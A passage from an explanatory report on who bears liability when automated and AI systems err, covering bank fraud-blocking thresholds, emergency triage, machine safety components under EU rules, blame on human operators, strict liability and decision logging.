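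The European Commission and Britain have both moved to relax this rule, though. In November 2025 the Commission proposed letting firms rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most significant automated decisions if safeguards are in place, but keeps stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records.

The law may also forbid a bank to explain a decision to the customer. US banks must not tell a customer that they have filed a suspicious activity report. The report must describe in words what looked suspicious, but according to Uddin, the authority that receives these reports has given no guidance on how a model's output should support that description.

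Compensation for wrong automated decisions can take years. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software that accused about 40,000 people of fraud. A later review of some 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone found no fraud in 93 percent of them. Michigan's highest court confirmed only in 2022 that the victims could seek damages from the state, which then settled for $20 million. The software followed fixed rules, so failures on this scale can happen without a learned model.

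### Who pays for fraud, and what that does to blocking

The laws are more specific about fraud that banks fail to stop. They distinguish payments made by a thief from payments that a customer was tricked into making.

| Rules | A thief makes the payment | A scammer tricks the customer into paying |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The bank refunds all but £35 at most | The sending and receiving banks each pay half of a refund of up to £85,000 |
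| United States, Regulation E | The customer bears up to $50 if they report a lost card within two business days, up to $500 if later, and possibly more after 60 days | Usually the customer bears the loss |
| European Union, rules agreed but not yet in force | The bank refunds the full amount | The bank refunds the full amount if the scammer posed as the bank |

The British rule on scams has applied to domestic bank transfers since October 2024. Banks may deduct up to £100 from the refund and may refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless those customers were vulnerable. To get the EU refund, customers must tell both the police and the bank, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. PwC Legal (2026) adds that the new rules require both the payer's and the payee's bank to monitor transactions, and make them strictly liable for monitoring failures. Strict liability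 means the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness.

Parliament's economic committee approved the EU rules on 5 May, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). They should apply about 21 months after publication, according to Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026). They had not yet been published in June, so they are very unlikely to apply before March 2028.

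These rules change how likely a scam must be before blocking a transfer saves the bank money on average. Suppose a needless block costs the sending bank £20, and a customer wants to send £1,000. If the customer bears the whole loss from a scam, blocking never saves the bank money. If the bank has to refund half (ignoring the deduction), the formula for costs of error gives 20 / (20 + 500), so the bank should block the transfer if the probability of a scam is above 3.8 percent. If it has to refund everything, the threshold falls to 2 percent.

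Making banks pay for scams therefore protects victims but leads to more blocked salaries and house purchases. A lawmaker could balance this by making banks pay for wrongful blocks too. If each wrongful block cost the bank another £100 in compensation, the blocking threshold for a bank that pays half the refund would rise from 3.8 to 19 percent. Neither threshold is correct in itself, but if banks pay for only one kind of error, they will make more of the other.

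Penalties can also push banks toward blocking too many payments. In 2024 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank £29 million, partly because its automated screening had for years checked customers against only a fraction of the sanctions list. A bank that stops too many honest payments is less likely to face such a fine.

Splitting the refund gives the receiving bank a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money, which the sending bank can't see. But each bank weighs only half of the loss when deciding whether to act. The EU deal also makes online platforms liable to banks if they fail to remove fraudulent content after someone reports it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, objected that this would make it easier for fraudsters to continue, according to Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement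 on new Payment Services Regulation*. The association has a financial interest, since its members would bear some of the cost, but a bank that can pass on its losses does have less reason to prevent them.

### Rules that give the bank more time

Under English law, a bank must generally carry out its customer's payment instructions. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that Barclays had no general duty to stop Fiona Philipp and her husband from sending £700,000 to scammers, because she had authorised the payments herself. A bank that held up such a payment risked breaking its contract.

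Since October 2024, British banks have had express permission to delay a payment if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the payer. They may hold the transfer until the end of the fourth business day after the order, instead of the next business day, but only to make enquiries. They must normally tell the customer about the delay and pay any resulting interest and charges.

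The longer deadline makes human review possible. At a base rate of 0.1 percent, Bourla's model would raise 1,945 alarms a day at a bank that handles a million payments daily. If each review takes three minutes, the bank would need 97 hours of review a day, or about 13 full-time reviewers.

It is less clear when a model's score amounts to reasonable grounds, since most of its alarms would be false. A bank that delayed payments on such weak evidence might struggle to defend itself. In an older money-laundering case, a customer, Jayesh Shah, sued HSBC for more than $300 million over delayed transfers. HSBC won in 2012 after proving that its staff had really been suspicious. If no employee looked at a payment before the system held it, a bank would need to justify relying on the score.

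The EU deal instead requires the receiving bank to freeze any transaction it finds suspicious. Software can still make the first decision within ten seconds, but a person can then decide whether to release the money. As with the British rule, this helps only if the bank has enough reviewers and the customer can do without the money in the meantime.

### An under-triaged call

Suppose a man with chest pain calls for an ambulance. Software suggests that his case is minor, the dispatcher agrees, and the ambulance arrives three hours later, after he has died.

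In England, his family could sue the ambulance service for negligence. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), a woman having an asthma attack waited about 40 minutes for an ambulance and suffered brain damage. The Court of Appeal held that the service owed her a duty of care once it had accepted the call, and that the service had no good reason for the delay. A service with too few ambulances might have a better defence, because the court treated disputes over how to allocate scarce resources as a different kind of case.

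The police have much wider protection. In 2009 Joanna Michael rang 999 and said that her former partner was threatening to kill her. The force that took the call passed it to a second force without mentioning the threat, and the second force gave it a lower priority. Her former partner killed her before officers arrived. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court ruled by five to two that the police owed her no duty of care in negligence, though her family could pursue a human rights claim. The same error by triage software could therefore make an ambulance service liable in negligence but not a police force.

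A family suing an ambulance service over a delay must show that earlier help would probably have saved the patient. They can probably show this if the delay cut the patient's chance of survival from 80 to 30 percent, but not if it cut it from 40 to 25 percent, because the patient would probably have died anyway. The House of Lords refused to compensate patients for such a lost chance in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). If software delays cut the chance of survival from 40 to 25 percent for 100 patients, about 15 more would die, and none of their families could recover damages for the death. Lawsuits alone would then give the service no financial reason to correct the software.

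American emergency services are often immune from claims even when they were careless. Many states lift this immunity only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A federal law gives providers of 911 communications at least as much protection as their state gives local telephone companies. Lawmakers wrote these rules mainly for firms that connect calls, and it is uncertain whether they cover a supplier whose software judges how urgent a call is.

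Immunity has limits. In *Norg v. City of Seattle* (2023), Washington's Supreme Court let a couple sue over a delay after emergency crews went to the wrong address. The court held that the city had to take reasonable care once it responded to their call. A similar argument might apply when Seattle's dispatchers transfer a caller to the nurse line on the software's advice, but no court appears to have ruled on such a case.

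The case for immunity is that call handlers must act quickly on poor information, and that lawsuits would take money from the service. Those reasons are weaker for a supplier, which can test its software for months without a caller on the line. A supplier with full immunity would also have less reason to pay for such tests.

### An injured machine operator

Suppose a worker reaches into a press to free a jammed part. A camera with a learned model is meant to stop the press when it detects a hand, but the model doesn't recognise one in a dark glove.

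The EU's Machinery Regulation will set the manufacturer's duties from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that the regulation's list of products needing stricter assessment includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The manufacturer must have an outside body assess any such component. The risk assessment must also cover hazards from the way the component is meant to evolve after sale, and the control system must not let the machine act outside its defined task and space.

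A model that keeps learning in the factory clearly falls under this wording. Manufacturers may dispute whether it also covers a model that they train once and then leave unchanged. The difference hardly matters to a worker whose gloved hand is in the press, since either model can fail to detect the glove.

The AI Act would have added its own duties for machinery, but the July 2026 amendment moved them into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must write equivalent requirements that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP expects manufacturers to avoid a second assessment as a result, but points out that the protection will depend on those requirements.

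The amendment also redefined "safety component". According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software used only to improve performance or efficiency no longer counts, but software whose failure would endanger health and safety still does. An agent that speeds up the press could therefore count or not, depending on what happens when it fails. The manufacturer can argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody only if an independent light curtain stops the press whenever someone reaches in.

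In Germany and most of the United States, accident insurance pays injured workers regardless of who was at fault, and in return they usually can't sue their employer. In Britain, workers can sue an employer that failed to provide safe equipment, and employers must carry insurance for such claims.

The worker may also have a claim against the manufacturer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. The worker has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court may also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

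A maker can still be liable for dangerous behaviour that a model learned after it was sold. But most countries allow a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A factory that substantially modifies the press, perhaps by connecting an agent that changes how it moves, can become liable as a manufacturer.

The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data. The man with chest pain might therefore have a claim under it if the triage software was defective, but the employee with the blocked salary would not, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. A separate proposal would have made it easier to prove fault against those who use AI, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

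### Blaming the nearest person

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people tend to blame the human closest to an automated system, even if that person had little control over it. She compared the operator, who takes the blame and protects the reputation of the system and its maker, to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which the pilots suddenly had to take over from the autopilot.

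A later case fits her argument. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software failed to predict her path, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

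The main difficulty with the argument is that if a firm's failures excused everyone who supervised its systems, supervisors would have less reason to pay attention. In the same case, investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. A court can also divide the blame, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it held a Tesla driver 67 percent responsible for a fatal crash and the company 33 percent.

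Elish's examples show that misplaced blame happens, but not how often. In the BT and Knight Capital cases, the companies paid the penalties, and after Buncefield a court fined Total, one of the depot's owners, £3.6 million. Employers are also usually liable for their employees' negligence at work. A dispatcher who follows a bad suggestion is therefore unlikely to pay damages personally, but may still lose their job or a professional licence.

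The risk of blame can affect the decision itself. If a patient dies after a dispatcher follows the software, the dispatcher can blame the software, but rejecting a correct suggestion goes on record as the dispatcher's own mistake. A service that disciplines people only for rejecting suggestions will encourage them to agree with the software, which weakens the human check.

One workable test of responsibility is whether the person had the information, time and authority to change the outcome. A dispatcher who hears "he isn't breathing" and ignores it meets all three conditions. A refinery operator with 72 seconds to notice a fault, understand it and close a valve doesn't have enough time, so responsibility belongs to whoever decided that an operator would be enough protection.

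### Strict liability for the user or the maker

Strict liability would avoid much of the argument over fault by making a firm pay for the harm its system causes, whether or not it was careless. Victims rarely have the data to prove carelessness, while the firm has the logs, chooses the system and can insure itself. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that strict liability also gives a firm a reason to use a dangerous technology less. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the harm it causes, however often it uses the technology.

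One objection to strict liability is that the service pays for the deaths its software causes but gets no credit for those it prevents. Suppose triage software saves 50 patients whom dispatchers would have missed, but ten others die because of errors that dispatchers would not have made. At £1 million for each death, strict liability costs the service £10 million, and it might go back to relying on dispatchers, even though more patients would die. Under a negligence rule, the service might pay nothing, leaving ten families without compensation while other patients benefit from the software. A public fund could compensate the families without discouraging useful software, but the service would then need another reason to prevent such deaths, such as a contribution to the fund that rises with its error rate.

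Whether the user or the maker should be liable depends on who controls the risk. A bank chooses its threshold, its fallback and the number of reviewers, so it is the better party to hold liable for a wrongly blocked payment. If a camera misses gloved hands, the maker is the better party because it can correct the fault for every factory at once. Control is divided when an agent is built on a general language model, because the developer knows how the model was trained but the user chooses the agent's instructions and the systems it can operate.

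The AI Act partly addresses this problem. A service that turns a general AI system into a triage tool takes over the provider's duties. The original supplier must then hand over documentation and describe the system's known failure modes, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. In that case, the service could be responsible for a model it cannot properly examine, so its safest choice would be to buy from a supplier that accepts the intended use in writing.

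Strict liability also leaves claimants having to prove that the error caused the harm. The family of the man whose chance of survival fell from 40 to 25 percent would still lose in an English court because they could not prove that the delay killed him. For such cases, an audit that counts missed emergencies across thousands of calls gives a service a stronger reason to improve than any single lawsuit.

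### Records that let an investigator reconstruct a decision

Suppose the limit for a payment is 10 seconds and an agent's refusal arrives after 10.2. The fallback has already refused the payment, so the agent's answer has no effect. If the log records only "refused by AI", an investigator will examine the wrong component. The agent's and fallback's clocks must also agree to well within 0.2 seconds, or nobody can tell which decision came first.

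| Record | What an investigator can find out |
|---|---|
| Every input, with the time of each reading | Whether the data was wrong or out of date |
| Model version, instructions, threshold and permissions | Whether a recent change caused the decision |
| The score or proposed action, and each request the agent sent to another system | What the model contributed |
| Results from the validator and interlocks | Why the safeguards let the action through |
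| Arrival, answer, deadline, fallback and time of effect | Which component made the decision |
| What the person saw, what they did and whether the action was still reversible | Whether the person could have prevented the harm |
| The later outcome and any correction | Whether the same error affected others |

An agent's written reasoning is worth keeping, but it may not show what led to the decision. Investigators can learn more by running the same model on the recorded inputs many times, changing one input at a time. That requires the supplier to keep old model versions. If the supplier has deleted the version that made the decision, even a complete log may not show whether the agent would have decided differently with correct data.

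The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists the purposes as identifying risks and substantial modifications, and monitoring the system after its sale and in use. These purposes overlap with a victim's needs but do not include helping a victim prove a claim. Because of the fraud exception, a bank's payment model need not meet this duty.

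A firm could also lawfully delete the evidence long before a claim arrives. Users of high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and the Machinery Regulation requires data on safety software's decisions to be kept for one year. But an injured person generally has three years to bring a claim under the Product Liability Directive.

Storage limits do not justify such short retention periods. If each payment decision takes 5 kilobytes, a bank with a million payments a day would need about 5.5 terabytes to keep three years of records, which fits on one hard disk. Emergency recordings and camera images need more space and raise serious privacy concerns. A service could keep the full record of every complaint, override, near miss and serious injury, plus a random sample of ordinary decisions, and restrict who may open these records.

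The firm under investigation should also not have sole control of the record. In *Kent v Griffiths*, the trial judge found that the ambulance crew's record of its arrival time was false. A service can send a digital fingerprint of each log to an outside body every day, which would reveal later changes without disclosing any caller's medical details.
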